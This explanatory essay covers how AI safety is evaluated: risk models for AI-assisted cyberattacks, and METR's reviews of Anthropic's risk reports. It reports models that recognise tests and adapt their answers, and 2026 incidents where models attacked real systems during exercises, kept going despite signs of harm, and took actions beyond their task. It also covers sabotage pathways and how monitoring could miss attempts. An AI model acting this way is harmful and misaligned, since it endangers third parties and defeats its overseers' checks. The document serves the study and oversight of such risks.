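Novices may face some obstacles even with a perfect adviser. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. Only a new trial could show how much such obstacles still limit novices. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the laboratory work ended, long enough for developers to release more capable models. A developer that waited for such a trial before every release would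 have to slow down considerably.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

Ability tests show what a model can do, but a developer that relies on a model's good behaviour has to show how it will behave, including in situations nobody has tested.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are in a test. A model that notices may give the answers its evaluators want instead of behaving as it would with real users. Small inconsistencies in a simulated company's files or tools can reveal the test.

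Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests. By the rule of three, its rate of bad behaviour is probably below 0.3%. If the model recognised 900 of the tests and behaved differently as a result, only the other 100 are informative, and the bound rises to 3%. The developer may not know which 100, because models don't always write down everything that influences them.

Rules that depend on passing a test are weaker if a model can recognise the test. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use a new model, a sensible precaution after the Hugging Face incident. But a misaligned model that recognised the evaluation could behave well until it passed.

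### When models mistook the real world for a test

In 2026, Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake and attacked real systems while treating them as part of an exercise. Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth. In each case, an outside company had built a hacking exercise and told the model that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the exercise connected to the internet.

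In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to access a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An unreleased research model concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet. It stopped attacking when it detected its mistake, but in most reruns it continued.

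Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier conversation, and they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, Mythos 5 said more often that it might cause harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue its task, and that the company had been wrong to rely so heavily on what the model said it believed.

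The incidents also show how much a measured rate of bad behaviour depends on the situations tested. Anthropic found the first three among about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, or one incident per 47,000 transcripts. When it recreated key features of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Behaviour that is very rare across all tests can be typical in one kind of situation. Here, that situation was an exercise that had mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its limits, which Anthropic had never tested. Its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

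Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30% of the simulated runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. On the real internet, they might have stopped, or they might have convinced themselves to continue, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is therefore cautious about drawing conclusions from the lower figure.

AISI had a related incident with Claude Mythos 5 that did not involve a setup error. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had deliberately given its AI agents internet access because real attackers would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests.

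A realistic test gives better evidence about a model, but it can do real damage if the model behaves badly. Cutting the model off from the internet protects the public but makes the test less realistic and easier for the model to recognise.

### Which evidence can support which claims?

The kinds of evidence below run from the most to the least reliable basis for the claim beside them.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What remains uncertain |
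|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds at a realistic dangerous task | It has the ability under those conditions | Whether it would succeed against defences the test left out |
| A large, recent uplift study | The model helps people like the participants by about this much | How much it would help more skilled or determined people |
| The model fails easy versions of the task despite thorough elicitation | It probably lacks the ability with today's tools | Whether better tools will change that |
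| Skilled testers fail to get past the safeguards | Attackers will struggle to use known methods | Whether someone will find a new method |
| The model behaves well in tests | It behaves well in similar situations, if it doesn't treat tests differently | What it will do in unfamiliar situations |

Benchmarks are most useful for deciding which of these studies to run. A low score may justify a simple inability argument, and a high score is a reason to run a realistic test or an uplift study.

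The most reliable evidence in the table shows that a model is dangerous, which does not help a developer trying to prove that it is safe. As models improve, the developer also has to rely on evidence lower in the table, because the model stops failing the tests and the safety case then depends on safeguards or good behaviour. Good behaviour is last because evaluators cannot reliably tell when they have tested it enough. They can test ability by improving the tools and prompts until the scores level off, but a model that has behaved well so far may act badly 80% of the time in the next situation they try.

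## How are test results turned into an estimate of harm?

Evaluations measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves, while a risk tolerance limits harm. A model that can write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, does no damage until a criminal uses it in an attack. The damage then depends on how many criminals try and how often, what else they need, and what defences they meet.

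Ransomware gangs need some things that have little to do with ability. Many rent their tools from larger criminal groups, and one of these, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. An AI model that writes flawless code doesn't give them the money for the deposit or the criminal contacts.

A risk model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to harm, with a likelihood or size estimated for each step. For deliberate attacks, the basic calculation is:

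expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

AI can change all four factors. If it doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected harm quadruples.

### Six steps from a test to a loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from SaferAI, sets out a six-step method for estimating harm from test results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, presents it as one of two current proposals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized businesses, copy their files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

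The researchers choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which can give hundreds of combinations. They keep those that are realistic, common in past records and likely to change with AI. Their nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

Each scenario is split into steps, because narrow steps are easier to match to a test. But if experts each imagine a different way of carrying out a narrow step, their combined answers may describe an attack that could never happen. The ransomware scenario has nine uncertain steps, and the gang must succeed at every one.

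**Set a baseline without AI.** For ransomware, the researchers' best guesses were:

| Factor | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (plausibly 1 to 40) |
| Attacks per gang each year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Loss per successful attack | About $0.8 million |

Multiplying these together gives a loss of about $102 million a year. The chance of success is low even though each step has at least a 50% chance of working. For example, a gang has a 60% chance of getting in and then a 50% chance of running its malicious code.

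The figure of ten gangs comes from a chain of rough judgements. The researchers started with about 700 ransomware crews and assumed that 200 were the right size. They estimated that 80 of those attacked businesses of this kind, that 32 of the 80 stole and encrypted files, and that about ten of the 32 broke in through software flaws. As a check, they took the ransoms these gangs would collect, scaled them up to the whole industry, and got $600 million a year, compared with a recorded total of $813 million for 2024.

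Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. The benchmarks were sometimes a poor match for the skill in question. For example, neither tests negotiation, so they used Cybench, which includes cryptography puzzles, to estimate how much AI would help a gang extract a ransom.

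To estimate how AI changes the risk, experts consider an AI model that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty. They then estimate each factor in the risk model for attackers who have full use of that AI.

The experts' estimates are combined using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves any general optimism or pessimism in that expert's answers.

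### The results for nine kinds of attack

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. Expected losses from amateur phishing rose the most, because AI could help write personalised emails and research victims. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios.

Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the estimators thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. A flaw in the estimates also lowered the average, because the ranges with AI were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges and so left out some of the rare, very large values. These decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

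For ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, the simulation gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every task in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The high figure in the first row is about 200 times the low one. The most likely figure is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but AI may add more harm than that small difference suggests. The baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, and in a spread this lopsided the average is well above the most likely value.

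The first row assumes AI that solves about half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench. The second row is probably closer to the leading models of late 2026, which can take over AISI's hardest simulated network. Improvements beyond that row do not change the risk model's estimate.

All the figures in the table come from simulated experts. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five characters, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. Nine human experts also estimated the risk in the ransomware scenario, and they predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

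The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the humans' by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of gangs, the attacks per gang and the loss per attack were each 70% too low, the total loss would be too low by a factor of 37.

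The human experts may have been the ones who were wrong. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates of AI's effect to compare with the simulated values, although one expert checked those values for implausible answers. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Measuring an attacker's costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examine how much cheaper AI could make an attack. They analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven common types of attack. They then looked for bottlenecks, which they define as phases that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

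To find the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated how much work and money it would take to repeat 13 major historical attacks without AI. On average, they estimated that preparing the malicious software would take 36% of the resources, researching the target 19%, and installing the software 3%. If AI eliminated the resources needed for preparation, an attacker could carry out nearly 1.6 attacks with what one attack required before, while eliminating those needed for installation would make little difference.

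Developers can use the approach to choose which abilities to test. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing evaluations focused heavily on exploiting software flaws and often didn't cover evading detection. Yet the model they tested, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 40% of the tasks on evasion and similar skills and only 6% of those on exploiting flaws.

Estimating the cost of an attack doesn't require guessing how many criminals there are, but a safety case that makes a claim about harm still needs that guess, because a cheaper attack does damage only if someone carries it out. Cost averages can also depend heavily on one case. The final phase of an attack, in which the attackers steal or destroy what they came for, cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 when the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds was excluded.

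*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* treats estimating probabilities and estimating costs as complementary approaches. It favors probabilities because they apply to more kinds of risk and because costs combine things that are hard to convert into one another, such as time, money and knowledge. But it acknowledges that costs may be a simpler measure of how much AI helps.

### Asking experts for numbers

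Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists to estimate quantities that nobody has measured. The nuclear industry also uses it. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

For each factor and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and each made a second set of estimates alone. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with reasons, in each round. The process takes weeks or months, so the researchers tried simulated experts for the remaining scenarios.

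The human experts disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the AI they were considering became more capable. Their disagreement about probabilities did not grow in this way, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Some argued that AI could increase the number of attacks by taking over the slowest work, such as finding flaws and writing code to exploit them. Others doubted that gangs would want to attack much more often, because more attacks could draw attention to them. Further tests of an AI model would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how criminals behave.

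A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert's value with AI was only a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same value for every level of AI ability. Experts also did not always allow for being in a minority by giving wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average was strong for some experts (0.8) but almost absent for others (0.08).

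Even complete agreement would not have shown that the experts were right. Murray and colleagues point out that no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in a factor such as the number of gangs. There is therefore no record of how accurate experts are on these questions. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study that tried the approach on one step of an attack, suggested more participants and longer discussions. Those changes might make the estimates more consistent but would not check them against real events.

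In one small check, SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a baseline risk model before sending it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring about the baselines, which describe crimes that experts have seen, but it is weak evidence of whether experts can predict the effect of AI that doesn't exist yet.

A better check would be to publish predictions before an uplift study and compare them with the results, which SaferAI hopes to do. Crime data could also help, because one of the ransomware risk models predicts a rise in attacks per gang that should be large enough for security companies to notice. But AI and crime are both changing quickly, so it would be hard to attribute a rise to a particular level of AI ability.

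### When the tolerance falls inside the range

Suppose a company estimates the yearly loss from attacks on hospitals that use its model. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 10 | 40 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 10% |
| Loss per successful attack | $50 million | $500 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $2 billion |

If the company will tolerate an expected loss of $100 million a year, the safety case neither passes nor fails.

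Multiplying all the low values and all the high values exaggerates the spread, because the three factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. A simulation can account for this. If the factors are independent and each is log-uniformly distributed, meaning that every doubling within its range is equally likely, 90% of the results fall between about $32 million and $630 million. This range is 20-fold rather than 200-fold, but it still includes the tolerance. The chance that the expected loss exceeds the tolerance is about 64%, though that figure depends on assumptions the company may have no evidence for.

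Removing the largest uncertainty might still leave the estimate too wide to support a decision. If the company learned that each successful attack would cost exactly $100 million, the expected loss would still range from $20 million to $400 million.

### Are such numbers falsely precise?

An appendix to the ransomware study gives the most likely yearly loss as $103,297,672.4354, even though the estimate's low and high values differ by a factor of 200. The extra digits are only unrounded computer output, but they illustrate the common objection that numerical estimates of AI risk look far more reliable than they are.

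Publishing a range only partly answers the objection, because the range covers the experts' doubts about the factors in the risk model but not whether the risk model is right. Several simplifications could make the estimate too low:

- The risk model gives no probability to routes of attack that it leaves out.
- It treats the number of gangs and their chance of success as separate, although easier attacks would probably attract more gangs.
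- Experts estimate average losses and may not allow enough for rare, enormous ones.
- If evaluators fail to draw out an AI model's full ability, the estimates for every scenario will be too low at once.

Other simplifications could make the estimate too high. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get round all of an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't improve in response. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, so the true figure could be above or below the range.

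The objection is strongest for loss of control, which has no baseline without AI and no past catastrophes to count. The ransomware researchers could compare their baseline with recorded ransoms, and the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on their frequency. By the rule of three, even three years without a loss-of-control catastrophe would only make a rate above one a year implausible, and developers would have replaced their AI models several times by then. The 2026 incidents in which AI models attacked real systems during tests provide some data, but only on the early steps of such a scenario.

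Supporters of quantification reply that a qualitative grade depends on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. A reviewer who calls the ransomware risk "low" has also judged, perhaps unconsciously, how many gangs there are and how often they succeed. Two reviewers might agree on "low" even though one expects many attacks that nearly all fail and the other expects a few that usually succeed. They would probably want different safeguards, but the shared grade wouldn't show that they disagree.

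Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in losses. If yearly records show no change, the researchers know they need to review the model. A prediction of a "significant" rise would be much harder to disprove.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports a strong push, particularly from cyber insurers, to express the risk of cyberattacks in money. Insurers need at least an implicit estimate of the loss to set a premium, even though data on cyberattacks are scarce and attackers adapt so quickly that risk models based on past attacks soon go out of date.

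Expressing an argument in numbers makes it easier to check, but the numbers may still be inaccurate. A decision-maker may also trust a number more than a grade because it can be compared directly with a threshold. For loss of control, a numerical estimate is currently more useful for finding out where experts disagree than for showing that a tolerance has been met.

### What a wide estimate can decide

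In the hospital example, if the range is trustworthy, the estimate would show whether the model passes when the tolerance lies well outside that range. The model would pass if the company tolerated $5 billion a year and fail if it tolerated $5 million.

When the tolerance falls within the range of estimates, the company can work out how strong its safeguards need to be. A safeguard that cut the chance of success by 95% would reduce the highest estimate from $2 billion to $100 million, just meeting the tolerance. The company would then have to show that the safeguard was that effective, which is a narrower question than how much harm the model could do.

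As under ALARP, the company can also adopt a cheap safeguard without knowing the total risk. A safeguard that halved the chance of success would save at least $5 million a year, so it would be worth buying for $2 million.

Comparing safeguards doesn't require an accurate estimate of the total loss. A safeguard that blocks half of the attacks prevents twice as much loss as one that blocks a quarter, however many attacks there are.

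Murray and colleagues consider their results useful for setting priorities. In their risk models, AI helps attackers most when they get into a network, run malicious code and do the final damage. Defenders might start with those steps, although the pattern varied between scenarios and came from simulated experts.

A wide estimate can also show which research to do next. In the hospital example, the loss per attack is the most uncertain factor, so the company might study past hospital attacks before paying for another benchmark. If the main uncertainty were how much the AI model improves an attacker's chance of success, an uplift study would be a better use of the money.

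## How have published risk assessments fared under outside review?

Since 2025, Anthropic has published a series of risk reports in which it argues in detail that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of them, usually with access to non-public evidence. These reports and reviews are the best public test of how much evidence a safety case needs. METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk, but it has become less satisfied with the arguments as the models have improved.

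### The pilot report of 2025

The first report (Anthropic, 2025) concerned sabotage, in which a model acts on its own and against its developer's wishes in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might quietly spoil safety research or hide a weakness in code for a later model to exploit. The report rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 as very low but not negligible, relying largely on evidence from before 20 August 2025.

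The argument covered nine pathways to harm and rested on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks even when told to, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The first two are inability arguments, and the third concerns how the model behaves.

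METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence rigorous enough to support the conclusion. METR disagreed mainly with the report's second claim. A model may have to write out its reasoning to plan a complicated sabotage, but it can have a simple thought such as "this looks like a test" without writing it down. Opus 4 could therefore be doing some "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. METR thought this unlikely and did not think it would create a significant risk in a model of such limited ability.

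METR also disputed some smaller steps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign of limited ability, but a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by hiding its abilities, because people would then trust it with less. METR replied that such a model might prefer to wait for a better opportunity.

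METR's review improved the report before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems that METR pointed out.

### The report on Opus 4.6

In early 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* reached the same conclusion about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its argument now relied more on the model's good behaviour. Anthropic claimed that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its alignment assessment had found none, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. It added that the model's limited ability to plan and reason in secret would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under monitoring.

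METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals, because the model might have recognised the assessment's artificial scenarios as tests. The assessment had also missed some mild misbehaviour that METR knew of, so it might have missed something worse.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic gave very little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR did not expect to catch dangerous new abilities reliably.

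By asking questions, METR also learned of problems that readers of the public report could not have seen. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than reported, which was reassuring, but the flaws made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

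METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use mattered much more in the next review.

### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, covered several dangers. One was that a model might automate research and development, which could speed up progress in AI or in weapons faster than society could respond. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. Its argument had three steps:

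1. Opus 4.6 cannot do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and is not very close to doing so.
2. It therefore cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early sign of what models can do in other fields, so Opus 4.6 cannot automate dangerous research elsewhere either.

Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the first step depended mainly on the survey, which had 16 respondents.

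METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven of the 16 respondents chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. The report stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question again. METR considered the statement inaccurate, and Anthropic was expected to correct it.

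Even 16 answers of "under 50%" would not have supported the conclusion that the chance was very low, because that was the lowest answer available and respondents who put the chance at 40% would have chosen it too. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage.

The sample was also small. Even if all 16 had chosen the lowest answer without any follow-up, up to 17% of similar staff could plausibly have disagreed, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. In the first round, 31% of the sample disagreed.

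METR found several features of the survey that could have biased the answers towards reassurance. In the introduction, Anthropic told respondents that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. In the table containing the crucial question, it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It also followed up only with people whose answers were worrying. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It would have been fairer to question some of the other 11 respondents as well, since they could also have misunderstood the threshold.

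A larger and more neutral survey might still have been unreliable. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. METR especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it could do with better tools.

The later steps also had gaps. AI could make progress dangerously fast without fully automating research, for example if it ran every experiment and analysed every result while people chose the overall direction. METR therefore rated its agreement with the step from "cannot fully automate research" to "the risk is low" as uncertain. It thought the automation of AI research was probably an early sign of automation in other fields, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this.

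METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 helped persuade it, as did months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

### Evidence that arrives after release

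A safety case written before release cannot include evidence from months of public use. When Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6, it had the survey but not the later evidence that METR found convincing. The decision seems to have turned out well, but that does not show that the argument for it was sound.

Public use of a model gives better evidence about some dangers than others. If a model could easily do a researcher's job, many customers would have reason to find out and little reason to keep quiet. A model that sabotaged one experiment in 10,000 could go unnoticed for much longer.

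Some models are never released, so public testing provides no evidence about their risks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than the best one Anthropic sold. A company can use such a model to speed up its own research, which is where the danger from automated research would first arise.

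The review was also partly out of date when METR finished it. METR began work on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished review on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the report nor the review covered. METR recommended using evidence that might give earlier warning, such as how quickly Anthropic's training methods were becoming more efficient and how much it was spending on research.

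A developer could get some of the benefit of public use by releasing a model to a small group first. That would expose fewer people to the risk, though a small group would also be less likely to discover a rare problem.

### The August argument about misalignment

Anthropic published its second full Risk Report, covering events up to 15 July, on 14 August 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary, quotes the report's main definitions and claims.

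Anthropic defined the risk from misalignment as the total catastrophic harm it expects misaligned computations to cause despite safeguards. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. A secret plan counts even if the model's answer looks harmless, but an honest mistake does not.

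Most of the argument concerns misalignment that arises without anyone intending it and does harm through one of eight pathways, similar to those in the earlier sabotage reports. Anthropic divided this misalignment into three kinds. For each, the expected harm is the chance that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do without safeguards, multiplied by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The report's claims imply roughly these ratings:

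| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm without safeguards | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive (appears in many situations) | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent (appears only in narrow situations) | Low, when combined with harm | Rated together with chance | Low |

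Anthropic considered the risk from pathways not in the table low because it had thought carefully about what could go wrong. The table also omits deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic considered a low risk because few people would want to create it and it would be hard to do so unnoticed.

Much of the argument depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If a model cannot hide severe misbehaviour, the fact that nobody has seen any is good evidence that there is little of it. Anthropic accepted that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

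For most pathways, Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would need many attempts to do serious damage, that some of these would happen where the company was monitoring, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If monitoring had an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, a model that needed ten attempts would have about a 3% chance of escaping notice. That chance would rise to 100% if all ten attempts happened where nobody was monitoring.

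Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. The company discovered its models' first three attacks on real systems only when it searched old records of its hacking exercises. The late discovery is weak evidence against the first claim, because the models had not hidden their actions. It is stronger evidence against the claim about monitoring, because Anthropic had the transcripts but had not looked at them closely enough.

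Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If misalignment had spread through a model's behaviour without anyone detecting it, the monitoring would already have failed. He doubts that ruling out eight pathways is much evidence about the rest, because Anthropic had prepared for those eight in particular. A better test would be how its safeguards handled a danger it had not planned for.

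### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it was less certain of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The report included a review by an instance of Claude Mythos 5 with access to internal messages, documents and code. Mythos 5 described the misalignment section as largely faithful, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the rating. Publishing these criticisms was unusually open, but as Mythos 5 acknowledged in the review, a Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude models.

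The words "low" and "very low" tell outsiders little about the size of the risk. Two readers could accept every rating for unknown pervasive misalignment and still interpret them very differently, as in this invented example:

| Factor | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that it occurs ("very low") | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that it would cause a catastrophe without safeguards (not rated) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
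| Share not prevented ("somewhat low") | 40% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500,000 |

The two readers' results differ by a factor of 1,000. If the catastrophe killed at least 100 people, the first reader's figure would be 200 times the British nuclear limit for accidents of that size, and the second reader's would be a fifth of that limit. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" could likewise mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold.

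Anthropic gave one risk the same grade in both of its full Risk Reports even though the risk had grown, rating it "Very low, but higher than for previous models." The reviewers have also used these terms inconsistently. The summary of METR's 2025 review calls the risk of sabotage "low", while its main text calls the risk from internal use of Opus 4 "very low".

If Anthropic published even a wide range, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year, outsiders could tell how much had changed and compare the range with a risk tolerance.

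### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

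The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking answers and from recording suspicious ones, so nobody reviewed them. Outside vendors hired the contractors, and Anthropic believes someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

When Anthropic found the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse, although a few conversations might have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger. This conclusion depends partly on how well Sonnet 5 recognises disguised requests.

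The February report did not consider these platforms. Anthropic has since corrected its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". It also thinks similar problems are now more likely to exist elsewhere.

A filter's accuracy can matter less than whether every request goes through it. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but one in 20 bypasses it. About 6% of dangerous requests then get through, six times the 1% measured in testing, and even a perfectly accurate filter would only reduce that to 5%.

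METR did not catch the error in February because it had not reviewed the sections on biological and chemical weapons. It might have missed the problem anyway, since a weak step in a company's argument is easier to find than a platform the argument never mentions. To find the problem, someone would have to send a dangerous request through each platform and see whether the filter blocked it.

The August report also changed the threshold for help with novel weapons from a model that could "significantly help" attackers to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic stated that its models might provide significant help to such attackers but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger more precisely, but a reader who compared only the two reports' conclusions would not know that the test had changed.

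### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

The August report rated the risk from automated research as low. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. The company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up progress but said publicly that the pace had not yet doubled.

Anthropic was less definite in the version that METR read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

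METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

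METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure close to 1.3 or 3. Different calculations gave different answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
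| The same index under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
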